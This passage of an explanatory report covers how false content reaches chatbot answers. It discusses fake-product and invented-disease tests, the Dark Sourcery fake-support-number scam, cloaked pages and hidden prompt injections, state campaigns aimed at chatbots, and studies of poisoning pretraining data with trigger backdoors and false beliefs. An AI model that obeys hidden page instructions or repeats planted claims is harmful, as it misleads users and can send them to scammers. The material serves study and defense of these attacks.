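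CCTV's test in March 2026 was closer to commercial practice. An industry insider invented a fitness tracker called the Apollo-9, with features including "quantum entanglement sensing", and used a GEO program called Liqing to produce more than ten articles about it, including reviews by made-up customers and experts. China Media Project reports that a popular chatbot was recommending the tracker within hours, and that several platforms did so three days later. According to TechRepublic's *China Probe*, two chatbots ranked it among their top choices when asked to recommend a health bracelet, without the user naming the Apollo-9. CCTV didn't identify the chatbots, so nobody else can check those results.

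The personal site aritang reports that AI models now describe the Apollo-9 as CCTV's fake product, because news about the exposé has become the main source on it. But the models were no better at recognizing fakes in general. The day after the broadcast, a video creator repeated the method with another invented product, and it worked again.

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes the test with the most obvious warning signs. The researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by screens, and in early 2024 they published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that had not gone through peer review) about it. In the preprints, they thanked a colleague at the Starship Enterprise, and in at least one they stated outright that they had made everything up. By April, Microsoft's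 Copilot, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT were all describing the condition as real, sometimes in answer to questions about discolored eyelids that didn't mention its name. A few scientists made the same mistake and cited the preprints.

Osmanovic Thunström wanted to trace how models absorb information from their training data, but the April answers appeared so soon that at least some of them probably came from web search. The preprint server has since removed both papers.

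These tests show that the method can work with very little effort. We can't tell from them how often it works, because nobody reported how many times they asked each question or how many attempts failed. People are also more likely to write about successes than failures. No tester took the pages down and then measured how long the claim survived, so the evidence on duration is also weak.

### The Dark Sourcery campaign

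Scammers have used the same methods to put false contact details into AI answers. ZeroFox warned of this in July 2025, and in December the security company Aurascape described a campaign that planted fake airline support numbers on the web. Aurascape believed this was the first real campaign of its kind, though ZeroFox had already found a very similar one. In April 2026, ISPreview's *Virgin Media O2 UK Warn AI Tools Directing Customers to Fake Support* (2026) reported a warning from a large British telecoms company that criminals were exploiting AI tools to show its customers fake numbers and websites.

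The largest case became public in September 2026, when the Israeli security researchers Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz published a study of what they call Dark Sourcery. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that they detected attacks on 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb, Chase and Wells Fargo. The attackers post large numbers of false support pages, PDFs, reviews and video descriptions, then wait for an AI assistant to repeat the phone number they contain. They target stressful situations, such as a cancelled flight or a blocked bank account, when a customer is likely to call immediately. The people who answer sound professional and offer to do what the customer wants, but they overcharge or steal login details.

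The researchers built a system that checked the answers ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overview gave to questions in English. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские специалисты выявили кампанию внедрения фальшивых контактных данных в ИИ-платформы* (2026), they counted an answer as an attack if it contained a false contact detail and relied on a source apparently created to spread false information. They found tens of thousands of malicious pages.

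The second condition matters because assistants often give wrong phone numbers even when nobody has planted them. Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, from a marketing agency, found that ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode supplied a number in at least 97% of cases when asked for one. Because ordinary errors are so common, a wrong number alone is poor evidence of an attack. But judging why somebody created a page involves some guesswork, and the figure of 374 brands doesn't measure how often a customer would see a false number.

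Google told the researchers that misleading AI answers were outside the scope of its vulnerability reporting program. OpenAI closed their report because the results were not reproducible. The researchers agree that the results varied, since assistants give different answers to the same question, but a false answer that appears only sometimes can still do a lot of harm. Suppose a false number appears in 5% of answers. A tester who asks ten times has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of never seeing it. Among 10,000 customers who ask once each, about 500 will see it.

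Removing the pages is slow. Globes reports that thousands of new posts appear every day on government, university and social media sites, and that AI systems continue to draw on cached copies after the originals disappear. The attackers also disguise numbers typographically to get past filters, but language models can still read them. When the researchers contacted some of the affected companies, most replied that their own systems had not been breached and that the problem was not theirs to solve.

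### Text meant only for machines

Cloaking hides the false claim from people who open the planted page, so a suspicious person can no longer check it as they could in the earlier examples. The Hacker News' *New AI-Targeted Cloaking Attack Tricks AI Crawlers Into Citing Fake Info* (2025) describes a demonstration by the security company SPLX in which a website shows one version to ordinary browsers and another to the crawlers behind ChatGPT and Perplexity. A credit officer at Halden's lender who followed the link in an alert might find a harmless article about lorries and conclude that the monitor had made a mistake. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Great AI Manipulation* warns that organizations could unknowingly base hiring or compliance decisions on such pages.

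Not every page made for machines is deceptive. A site might give AI crawlers a plain-text version without menus or advertisements because it is easier to process. This practice becomes cloaking when the substance of the crawler version differs from what human visitors see.

Hidden instructions are a form of prompt injection. The page contains a command that visitors can't see, perhaps because the text is the same color as the background. A monitor that strips out formatting before passing text to its model will treat hidden and visible words alike. In December 2024, The Guardian tested ChatGPT's search tool on a fake product page for a camera. Without hidden text, ChatGPT's assessment was positive but balanced. With hidden instructions to be favorable, the assessment was always entirely positive, even when the page contained bad reviews. Hidden fake reviews also improved the assessment without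 any command, so removing instructions would not have been enough to protect the user.

Cloaked pages are difficult to count. A researcher has to fetch each page twice, once as a browser and once as an AI crawler, and a carefully built site can detect the fake crawler by its internet address. Hidden text is easier to detect, but much of it is legitimate, such as descriptions for blind users. The available counts come from narrower searches. In July 2025, Nikkei found 17 research preprints with hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only positive reviews. In February 2026, Microsoft reported finding more than 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies over two months. The prompts were in links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and instructed the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Both counts show that respectable organizations use hidden instructions, but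 neither can be used to estimate how common they are across the web.

Developers have made models better at ignoring such commands. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that malicious instructions succeeded in 23.6% of its tests on a browser agent without special safeguards, and in 11.2% with them. By November, it reported a rate of about 1% for its newer model Claude Opus 4.5, with improved safeguards, against an attacker that could adapt its attempts. The company ran these tests itself, and they measured attempts to make an agent do something harmful. A command that only makes a summary more favorable may be harder to catch.

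Attackers can mislead a model without giving it instructions. According to Aurascape, the airline scammers used no prompt injection, only false information on the public web. The same was true of the hot-dog, Apollo-9 and bixonimania tests. A model that ignores every instruction on web pages could still give a traveler the wrong phone number.

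## State campaigns aimed at chatbots and AI search

Governments and their contractors also publish pages, usually about wars and foreign policy, for chatbots to find. Counting the pages is much easier than finding out what they achieve.

Press reports often fail to distinguish between four outcomes: someone publishes a page, a chatbot's search retrieves it, the chatbot cites it in an answer, and a reader believes the claim or acts on it. Outsiders see only the answer, so they miss any page that the chatbot read but did not cite. A citation doesn't show that the chatbot accepted a page's claim, because the chatbot may cite the page to reject the claim. A chatbot that repeats a false claim without citing anything may have found it on another site, learned it in training, or gone along with a leading question.

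### The Pravda network

In February 2024, Viginum, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, described a network of at least 193 websites, which it called Portal Kombat. The sites posed as news outlets for particular countries or regions, but almost all their content was automatically republished from Russian news agencies and pro-Russian social media accounts. Researchers now usually call these sites the Pravda network, after the Russian word for truth, which appears in many of their addresses.

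NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted about 150 sites in the network in March 2025, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*. The sites covered 49 countries in dozens of languages, and NewsGuard had found at least 207 provably false claims on them. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day.

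In February 2025, the Project suggested that the network was trying to influence chatbots rather than human readers. It called this LLM grooming, which means publishing large amounts of propaganda in the hope that language models will absorb or cite it. The Project inferred this from the network's size and design, since the sites are awkward to use and few people visit them. There is some evidence that Russian propagandists have had the same idea. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But Axios does not report any link between Dougan and the running of the Pravda sites, and people who sell propaganda have reason to exaggerate what it can do.

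### Why one study found 33% and another 5%

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in March 2025 with 15 false claims that Pravda sites had spread. For each claim it used a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request like one a propagandist might make. Of the 450 answers, about 33% repeated the false claim, 48% debunked it, and the rest gave no real answer. In 56 answers, or 12%, the chatbot linked to a Pravda article.

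Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, got a much lower figure. On April 22, 2025, they put 13 questions in English to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) referred to a Pravda site.

Only four of the 21 answers that endorsed a false claim referred to Pravda. Gemini gave 14 of the 21, while almost all the Pravda references came from Copilot. The Pravda network copies its stories, so a chatbot can pick up the same claim from the Russian state media that published it first. The number of false answers is therefore a poor measure of the Pravda sites' influence.

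Of the 30 answers that referred to Pravda without supporting the claim, about two-thirds warned that it was unverified or linked it to known disinformation. The rest presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports". A person might ignore this, but a forecasting system that treats any report as evidence could change its estimate.

The type of question made a large difference:

| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers referring to Pravda |
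|---|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major outlets had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Questions taken from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Questions matching very specific Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (13%) |

For the ten narrow questions together, the rate was 34 out of 320, or about 11%, which is close to NewsGuard's 12%. So the two studies roughly agree on how often chatbots cite Pravda when someone asks about an obscure claim, although they tested different sets of chatbots. The overall rate depends on how many such questions a researcher includes. If s is the share of narrow questions and broad ones never lead to Pravda, the expected rate is

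s × 11%

The audit reported a rate of 8% using 13 questions, 10 of which were narrow. If one in 100 questions people actually ask about the war were that narrow, the rate would be about 0.1%.

The larger gap, between 33% and 5% for repeating false claims, probably comes mostly from how the prompts were worded. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed the claim was true or asked for help spreading it. Wording also mattered in a later study, published in October 2025 by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research group. Four chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in about 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to malicious ones.

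Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its rules for classifying answers. They also object that it used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and that it mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard did report debunks separately, so the last objection presumably concerns borderline answers. Its choice of prompts is easy to defend, because people who have just read a rumor do ask leading questions and propagandists do use chatbots to write articles. The 33% figure is reasonable to report as the result of a stress test, but it is misleading when quoted as the chance that an ordinary user will get Russian propaganda.

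The 5% figure comes from asking the same 13 questions 32 times each. The repetition shows how consistent the answers are, but it doesn't make the questions more representative. With so few questions, replacing two or three could change the result considerably. Both studies tested models that are several generations old by late 2026.

#### Grooming or gaps in coverage

Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids, where mainstream coverage is missing, explain the Pravda references better than grooming does. They reason that if grooming worked, Pravda links would appear in answers to all kinds of questions. The links appeared only in data voids, for example on very specific claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. Users receive false information only when the question is highly specific, the topic is poorly covered, and the chatbot's safeguards fail. In their view, the best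 remedy is more good reporting on neglected topics, and alarm about Russian manipulation could reduce trust in reliable news.

The audit is good evidence that the flood of articles has not displaced reliable coverage where it exists. It is weaker evidence about grooming, because grooming and data voids are compatible explanations. A network that publishes thousands of stories a day will fill many gaps in coverage, and an invented story about a laboratory creates a new one. A deliberate campaign would probably succeed on obscure topics first. The audit notes that people can create data voids artificially. It also provides little evidence about training, because the chatbots were searching the web when they answered.

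Data voids remain a concern for operators of AI monitors. Most chatbot users ask broad questions, but a monitor might ask about one town, one laboratory or one haulage company every day. The risk also depends on the assistant. If nearly all the Pravda references came from Copilot, then Copilot cited the network in roughly 40% of its 80 answers to narrow questions.

### Clock Tower X

Israel's campaigns are easier to trace than Russia's because its US contractors have to register as foreign agents and file their contracts with the Department of Justice. One contractor, Clock Tower X, works for Israel through the advertising group Havas. Its founder, Brad Parscale, managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign.

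The firm registered in September 2025. According to Responsible Statecraft, its contract required it to tailor at least 80% of its content to young people and set a goal of 50 million views a month. In the contract, the firm also promised websites that would "deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Influencing chatbots was thus one explicit aim of a large social media campaign.

Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* reports that Market Brew, a company in which Parscale's firm invests, built a simulated AI platform and tested which pages it picked up. The platform favored well-sourced pages with a factual tone and a tight structure, and the team created nine websites along those lines. Poulson's *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager* lists brands for different subjects, including PaxPoint for peace agreements, Econora for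 trade and FactSignal for rebutting criticism of Israel. Each site has a footer stating that Clock Tower X distributes the material for the State of Israel.

Most of the sites get only a few hundred visitors a month, according to the Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026), which carries an investigation by the news outlet Drop Site. The firm has kept publishing anyway, and a list of filings at the U.S. Department of Justice shows new material every few days through July 2026.

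Scott Stouffer, Market Brew's chief technology officer, told Axios that nobody can persuade an AI system directly. He said the work only makes a client's facts easier to retrieve when someone asks a relevant question. This is a fair description of generative engine optimization, much of which would be unobjectionable if the facts were accurate and the answer showed who had published them.

Parscale's team said that popular AI systems were using its material but declined to provide data. Outside tests disagree:

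- Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas in April 2026, using language from one of the sites. The answer cited none of them.
- Drop Site asked Perplexity in July whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. Perplexity answered "Yes", and its top source was Allyvia, one of the nine brands. Copilot also cited the firm's sites.

Both results could be correct, since the testers used different assistants and questions. Perplexity and Copilot seem to have cited the sites at least some of the time, which is the third outcome. Drop Site also asked five chatbots for the latest news from PaxPoint. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned that it was part of an Israeli campaign, while Perplexity and Copilot did not. A chatbot can therefore repeat a site's claim to a user without the footer that satisfies the law.

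Drop Site says in its headline that the campaign is working, and disinformation experts who reviewed its analysis agreed. That is a reasonable conclusion about whether some chatbots cite the campaign's content, but it isn't evidence that readers changed their minds. Axios mentions a Pew Research survey in which 60% of Americans viewed Israel unfavorably, up from 53% a year earlier. Opinion might have fallen further without the campaign, but any effect was too small to reverse the trend.

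### The Hanover Institute

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy looks like an American think tank, but it lists no researchers or address and apparently does not legally exist. Wullman (2026), in *124 reports in nine days*, relays The Guardian's findings about the site. Its operators published 124 reports totaling more than 560,000 words between August 6 and 14, 2026, including 73 on August 12 and 13.

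Almost every headline is a question someone might ask a chatbot, such as "Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?" The reports cite real sources, including UN agencies and Amnesty International, but consistently soften criticism of Israel. For example, 20 of them respond to accusations such as genocide by noting that no court has issued a final verdict. This is true, so the reports are closer to selecting evidence than fabricating it. The citations are also less varied than they look, since one 2022 study of antisemitic comments on Facebook accounts for 454 of them across 88 reports.

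Several details suggest that Hanover's operators wanted machines to read it. The site has a file that makes it easier for language models to process, according to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*. Porath (2026), in *Israel’s flailing chatbot army*, reports that its makers built it with res.ai, a service that studies how chatbots choose sources and helps clients write pages that chatbots will cite. Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza* adds that Res's website had a copy of Hanover's homepage, and that the copy reportedly disappeared after Politico asked about it.

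A language model probably wrote most of the reports. The detection tool Pangram classified all three reports tested as entirely AI-written, apart from their bibliographies. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) tested 12 reports with another tool, GPTZero, which flagged all of them, 11 with high confidence. Such tools make mistakes, but an output of 36 reports a day for two days also suggests AI authorship.

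#### The contractor's defense

The New York media company Piro runs the site for Israel's government advertising agency, again through Havas. Piro's co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, told Politico that the aim was to put "accurate, sourced facts into the public record" and counter misinformation about Israel. He did not describe the work as influencing AI, but he had advertised Piro's ability to influence AI for brands in a July LinkedIn post that Responsible Statecraft quotes.

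Parts of the defense are accurate. A disclosure at the bottom of each page names Piro, which has also filed the reports with the Department of Justice. The site says it omits researchers' names because the subject attracts harassment and because readers should judge the sources. Some reports contradict the Israeli government. According to one, there is only weak evidence for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's theory that foreign funding of universities explains antisemitic incidents there.

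None of this explains why Piro presented a government communications project as an independent research institute. Alice Lee, an analyst at NewsGuard, told Responsible Statecraft that the institute was "a perfect mimicry" of a credible American think tank, down to the generic name and the color scheme. The site discloses who paid for it at the bottom of the page, but a chatbot user sees only a citation of the "Hanover Institute for Public Policy".

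#### Did chatbots cite it?

In Politico's tests, ChatGPT and Perplexity cited Hanover in answers to neutral questions about subjects such as Gaza and antisemitism. Calcalist and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1659* (2026), among others, repeat this finding, but they rely on the same tests and are not independent evidence.

Midlane (2026) reports two more tests in *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF*. Novara Media asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity similar questions, and none cited Hanover. The Jerusalem Post found that Perplexity relied heavily on the site when asked whether the Israeli military was the most moral army. That question nearly matches the title of a Hanover report, so the test favored Hanover. Midlane also credits Politico's tests to Piro, apparently by mistake, which could lead readers to think the contractor had confirmed them.

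As with the false phone numbers in the Dark Sourcery study, a few failed attempts are weak evidence. Nobody in these reports asked enough questions to estimate a rate to compare with the 8% and 12% for Pravda. Still, the tests show that a site less than three weeks old can appear in answers on one of the most heavily covered subjects in the world, so data voids can't be the whole explanation, although Hanover's very specific headlines may fill small gaps in the coverage of a large subject.

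Piro kept publishing after the press exposed the site. The U.S. Department of Justice lists new material from the company as late as September 4.

### What the campaigns cost

Press reports give very different sums for this work because they refer to different contracts:

| Sum | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $6 million | Clock Tower X's first contract, to the end of 2025 | Responsible Statecraft |
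| $9 million | The value of that contract after a filing in December 2025 | Poulson |
| $31.5 million | Clock Tower X's work from April to October 2026, at $4.5 million a month | Clock Tower X's filing |
| $46.5 million | Clock Tower X's total in most press reports | Quincy Institute |
| $900,000 | Piro's work order of April 2026 | Piro's filing |
| $100,000 | Piro's later campaign, which includes the Hanover reports | Midlane |

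The first three sums add up to $46.5 million, which is probably where the press total comes from. But Poulson describes the $9 million as an increase from $6 million, so adding both would count the first $6 million twice. If so, the correct total is $40.5 million. Axios's April report that Israel had paid the firm $9 million supports this reading. If the December filing instead added $9 million to the original $6 million, $46.5 million is correct. Either way, most of the money belongs to 2026, although Politis attributes the whole sum to a 2025 contract. Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025) confirms that the first contract ran only to December 31 and was worth $6 million.

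We can't tell how much of this money was spent on influencing AI. In its June filing, Clock Tower X (2026) labeled all seven monthly payments "Digital Advertising" and described a nationwide campaign against antisemitism. The firm also makes videos, buys advertisements and sends text messages, so the $46.5 million isn't the price of the nine websites alone.

Responsible Statecraft reports a figure of $900,000 for Piro, while Midlane reports $100,000. The larger sum comes from a work order attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026), which Piro filed in June. The order is for a "Digital Storytelling Pilot" and allots $400,000 to video production. It does not mention Hanover or AI. The order only sets a price, and Piro declared in the filing that it had not yet received any money, although Responsible Statecraft writes that it had.

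The $100,000 fits Hanover much better, because the records Midlane describes connect the money to "factual, source-supported informational materials". 404 Media says the money paid for two months of work and that the invoice was filed on June 20. Everything-PR (2026), a public relations trade site, reports an updated Piro agreement dated July 20 and filed on July 29, so 404 Media may have the wrong month. Divided among the first 124 reports, $100,000 comes to about $800 each, but the true cost per report is probably lower because Piro continued to publish.

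Gizmodo's *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots* cites much larger totals of at least $100 million spent since 2023 on influencing opinion in the United States, and $1 billion worldwide. These totals cover all kinds of influence work, only some of which was content for chatbots.

### The International Burke Institute

Another false think tank came to light in the same month, but the evidence suggests its operators were trying to reach people. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 25, 2026) describes the company's ban on a group of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. The operators were promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Its website has an index of national sovereignty that favors Russia and disparages Western countries.

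To appear credible, the institute claimed on its site that its experts included Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. OpenAI checked 36 articles credited to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet, some of them credited to the wrong author. One article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist. Brandt adds in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the site listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, the US think tank where Brandt works, and that none of them had heard of the institute. The institute issued an angry rebuttal to press coverage but did not address UNICEF's denial that it was a partner. OpenAI could not determine how the Russian operators were connected to a handful of people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences.

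The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts for X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. They also replied to real Substack users and asked them to follow the institute, which a campaign written for crawlers would have little reason to do. Most posts got few views, though some related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. OpenAI does not name chatbots or AI search as a target, and it reports no case of a chatbot citing the institute.

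According to Brandt, Meta, which removed related activity from Facebook and Instagram, found that the operators had tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine research platforms. This could suggest that machines were a secondary target, because the bixonimania test showed that chatbots can treat invented papers on such a platform as real medical evidence. But fabricated papers also impress journalists and academics, which is reason enough to publish them. An AI monitor could still retrieve the copied articles or the sovereignty index, whatever audience the operators had in mind.

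## Planting content in training data

Planted pages can also influence a model trained on them, an effect that the chatbot tests of the Pravda network couldn't measure. This route is much slower than search. Chatbots repeated the story from the hot-dog test far too soon for anyone to have trained and released a new model, although Schneier titled his post about the test "Poisoning AI Training Data".

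### From web page to training data

Developers train a language model in two main stages. Pretraining uses text from billions of web pages. Post-training teaches the model to follow instructions and behave safely, using a much smaller set of examples that the developer has usually chosen more carefully. An outsider who publishes web pages can normally plant content only in the pretraining data.

Many of the pages come from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases about 2 billion pages a month. Developers usually extract the main text of each page, leaving out menus and advertisements, then remove pages that are too short, too repetitive or in the wrong language, and use a classifier to score the rest for quality. They also remove duplicates, which should hurt a network that posts the same story on 150 sites, but this step is often incomplete. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The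 World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found 118 million articles from state media in FineWeb, a widely used collection of filtered Common Crawl text. FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl, so a page that stays online can enter the training data several times. Removing duplicates across all crawls would have left 58 million of these articles.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text gets through. They inserted invented comments into copies of archived pages, so as not to spam real sites, and ran the pages through the filters of an open dataset called Dolma 3. About 3.4% of pages had comments, text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted ones, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters:

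0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

The team points out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3 (0.067%). But to reach that share, someone would have to comment on every page that has a comment section, and the inserted comments averaged under 40 words. Other developers' filters may be stricter or looser. The team also found that text planted in online advertisements almost never reaches the training data, because the archived copy of a page doesn't contain the text of its ads.

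Planting content in training data is slow as well as wasteful. The training data for Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, ended in December 2023, so a page published in January 2024 could only reach a later model. An outsider who plants a claim can't choose when it takes effect or which models learn it, and can't test whether it worked until a developer releases a model.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), an early paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, described two ways around this uncertainty. Some datasets were only lists of web addresses, so whoever bought an expired address could change what later users downloaded. Wikipedia publishes snapshots on a schedule, so a well-timed false edit could enter one before volunteers removed it. The team knew of no real attacks at the time and proposed remedies such as integrity checks and unpredictable snapshot times.

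In January 2026, Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a project that openly tries to feed corrupted text to AI companies' crawlers. The Pravda network may also reach training data indirectly, because Wikipedia articles cite it as a source, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025). DFRLab is a research group at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank.

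### The DFRLab study of Common Crawl

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, reports a search of the Common Crawl archive. By November 2025, the archive contained roughly 40,000 English-language Pravda pages, up from 37 a year earlier. The sites help crawlers by providing a full directory of their pages. Even if all 40,000 pages were in a single monthly release, they would make up only 0.002% of it.

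To see whether a model had learned such material, DFRLab gave it the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it continued with the rest. DFRLab used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model with no post-training. Chatbots are harder to test this way because post-training changes how they respond.

| Material | In Common Crawl | Could the model continue it? |
|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda pages | About 40,000 by November 2025 | Not testable, since most are newer than the model's data |
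| A January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, with false claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of Russia's Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| News pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms | Empty pages, because the crawler doesn't run the code that loads the text | No |
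| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Full text | Yes, one of them almost word for word |

The model also recalled phone numbers and web addresses from company announcements, which is worrying given how scammers already plant false support numbers.

A model couldn't guess a long article word for word, so the RT result is good evidence that the model trained on that text, but not of which site the text came from. The press release, which promoted a Chinese state documentary, also appeared on PR Newswire, and the model may have learned it there. The failures are weaker evidence that a text was missing from the training data, because models mostly memorize text they have seen repeatedly. DFRLab concludes from the Doppelgänger result that a page in the archive isn't necessarily in the training data. That is true, but the model could also have trained on those pages without memorizing them.

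A model that can recite RT's claims might still identify them as false when asked, and DFRLab doesn't report testing this. DFRLab writes that training data "has already been compromised", which is a fair description of the data but doesn't establish any effect on models' answers.

Brandizzi, in *The Digital Poisoners*, searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents and found nearly 2 million from Pravda-related sites in 2024 alone. That count probably includes ordinary newspapers such as Slovakia's Pravda and Ukrainska Pravda. About a third of the documents were in Slovak and another third in Ukrainian, only 2.68% qualified as hardcore propaganda, and the counts begin in 2013, about a decade before the network. Including ordinary newspapers would also explain why the high-quality part of Nemotron, a filtered Nvidia dataset, had 30 such documents per million and the low-quality part only 2.

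Developers can remove known propaganda sites before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual European model, describes filtering out Russian state propaganda and cites the exposure of the Pravda network as a reason.

### What 250 documents can do

DFRLab also writes that as few as 250 malicious documents can compromise a model's answers, but the experiment it cites showed something narrower. If the broader claim is true, 40,000 Pravda pages would be far more than enough.

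For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. The team added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise.

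Larger models didn't need more planted documents, although they trained on over 20 times as much clean text. This was surprising because earlier work had assumed that the attacker needed a fixed share of the training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, mostly poisoned 0.1% of the training data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be 260 million tokens (words or pieces of words), while the 250 planted documents contained about 420,000.

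Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the trigger survives post-training. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues later found that triggers planted in pretraining can survive clean post-training, and that they work better in larger models.

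A trigger phrase is much easier to plant than a false belief. The phrase appears nowhere else, so the model learns about it only from the planted documents, and adding clean text doesn't contradict them. Other text usually does contradict a false claim about the world. If someone publishes 250 articles saying that Halden's largest customer is bankrupt, the model will also learn from everything else written about that customer. The share of text about the customer that is false should therefore matter more than the number of false articles.

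### Experiments on beliefs

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) gave small models extra training on statements about 52 topics, mostly simple facts such as the capital of France, and varied the share of statements that were false.

| False share of the statements | Answers that matched the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55% |

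The extra training contained nothing else and came after normal pretraining. The same statements would probably have less effect if they were scattered through an ordinary training run.

Graf and colleagues tested more realistic conditions by pretraining models on web text that included planted statements favoring one of two competitors, such as Boeing over Airbus. When planted text made up 0.1% of the data, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favored company in 71.5% of comparisons, up from 52.5%. After clean post-training, the figure was 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a model trained without the planted text. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the largest kept less than 15%, so post-training removed more of it as models grew. For triggers, Hu and colleagues found the opposite, with post-training removing less of the effect as models grew.

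The planted text in that test looked like a conversation between a user and an assistant. When the team removed the labels, so that it read more like ordinary web text, the largest model showed no effect after post-training. Zhang and colleagues had found in 2024 that similar preferences measurably persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but they also wrote the planted text as conversations. The two teams used different post-training data, so it isn't clear how much of the effect would survive in a commercial model.

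Sufficiently intensive training can give a model a false belief that carries over into related tasks. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 invented documents per false fact. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the wrong temperature in related tasks. Plausible falsehoods usually survived counterarguments from another model, but claims that contradicted basic science were fragile. An outsider can't train someone else's model this way, but the result suggests that "Halden is struggling" would be easier to plant than "Halden doesn't exist".

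The best evidence from the real web concerns state media, which governments publish mainly for human audiences. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *State media control influences large language models* that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in an open training dataset shared long passages with material that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. For documents mentioning certain political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would miss most of them.

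The team then gave an older model, Llama 2, extra training on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Llama 2's earlier training included little Chinese, which probably made its answers easier to change. Commercial models also gave answers more favorable to China's government in Chinese than in English. Other differences between Chinese and English writing could explain some of that gap, but the experiment makes state media a likely cause. In a later replication on co-author Solomon Messing's website, solomonmg, newer models tended to be even more positive toward China in Chinese.

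State media can gain influence without publishing more. Li and colleagues count editorially independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, and report that state-controlled outlets' share of English pages in this category rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Part of the rise comes from applying 2025 classifications to every year, but the share still rose from 33% to 82% under 2022 classifications. The recent jump happened largely because independent publishers blocked crawlers. State media makes up only 0.19% of all English pages, compared with 7.8% of Belarusian pages and 17.8% of Uyghur pages, so an AI monitor working in a small language is more exposed.

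### What this could do to a monitor

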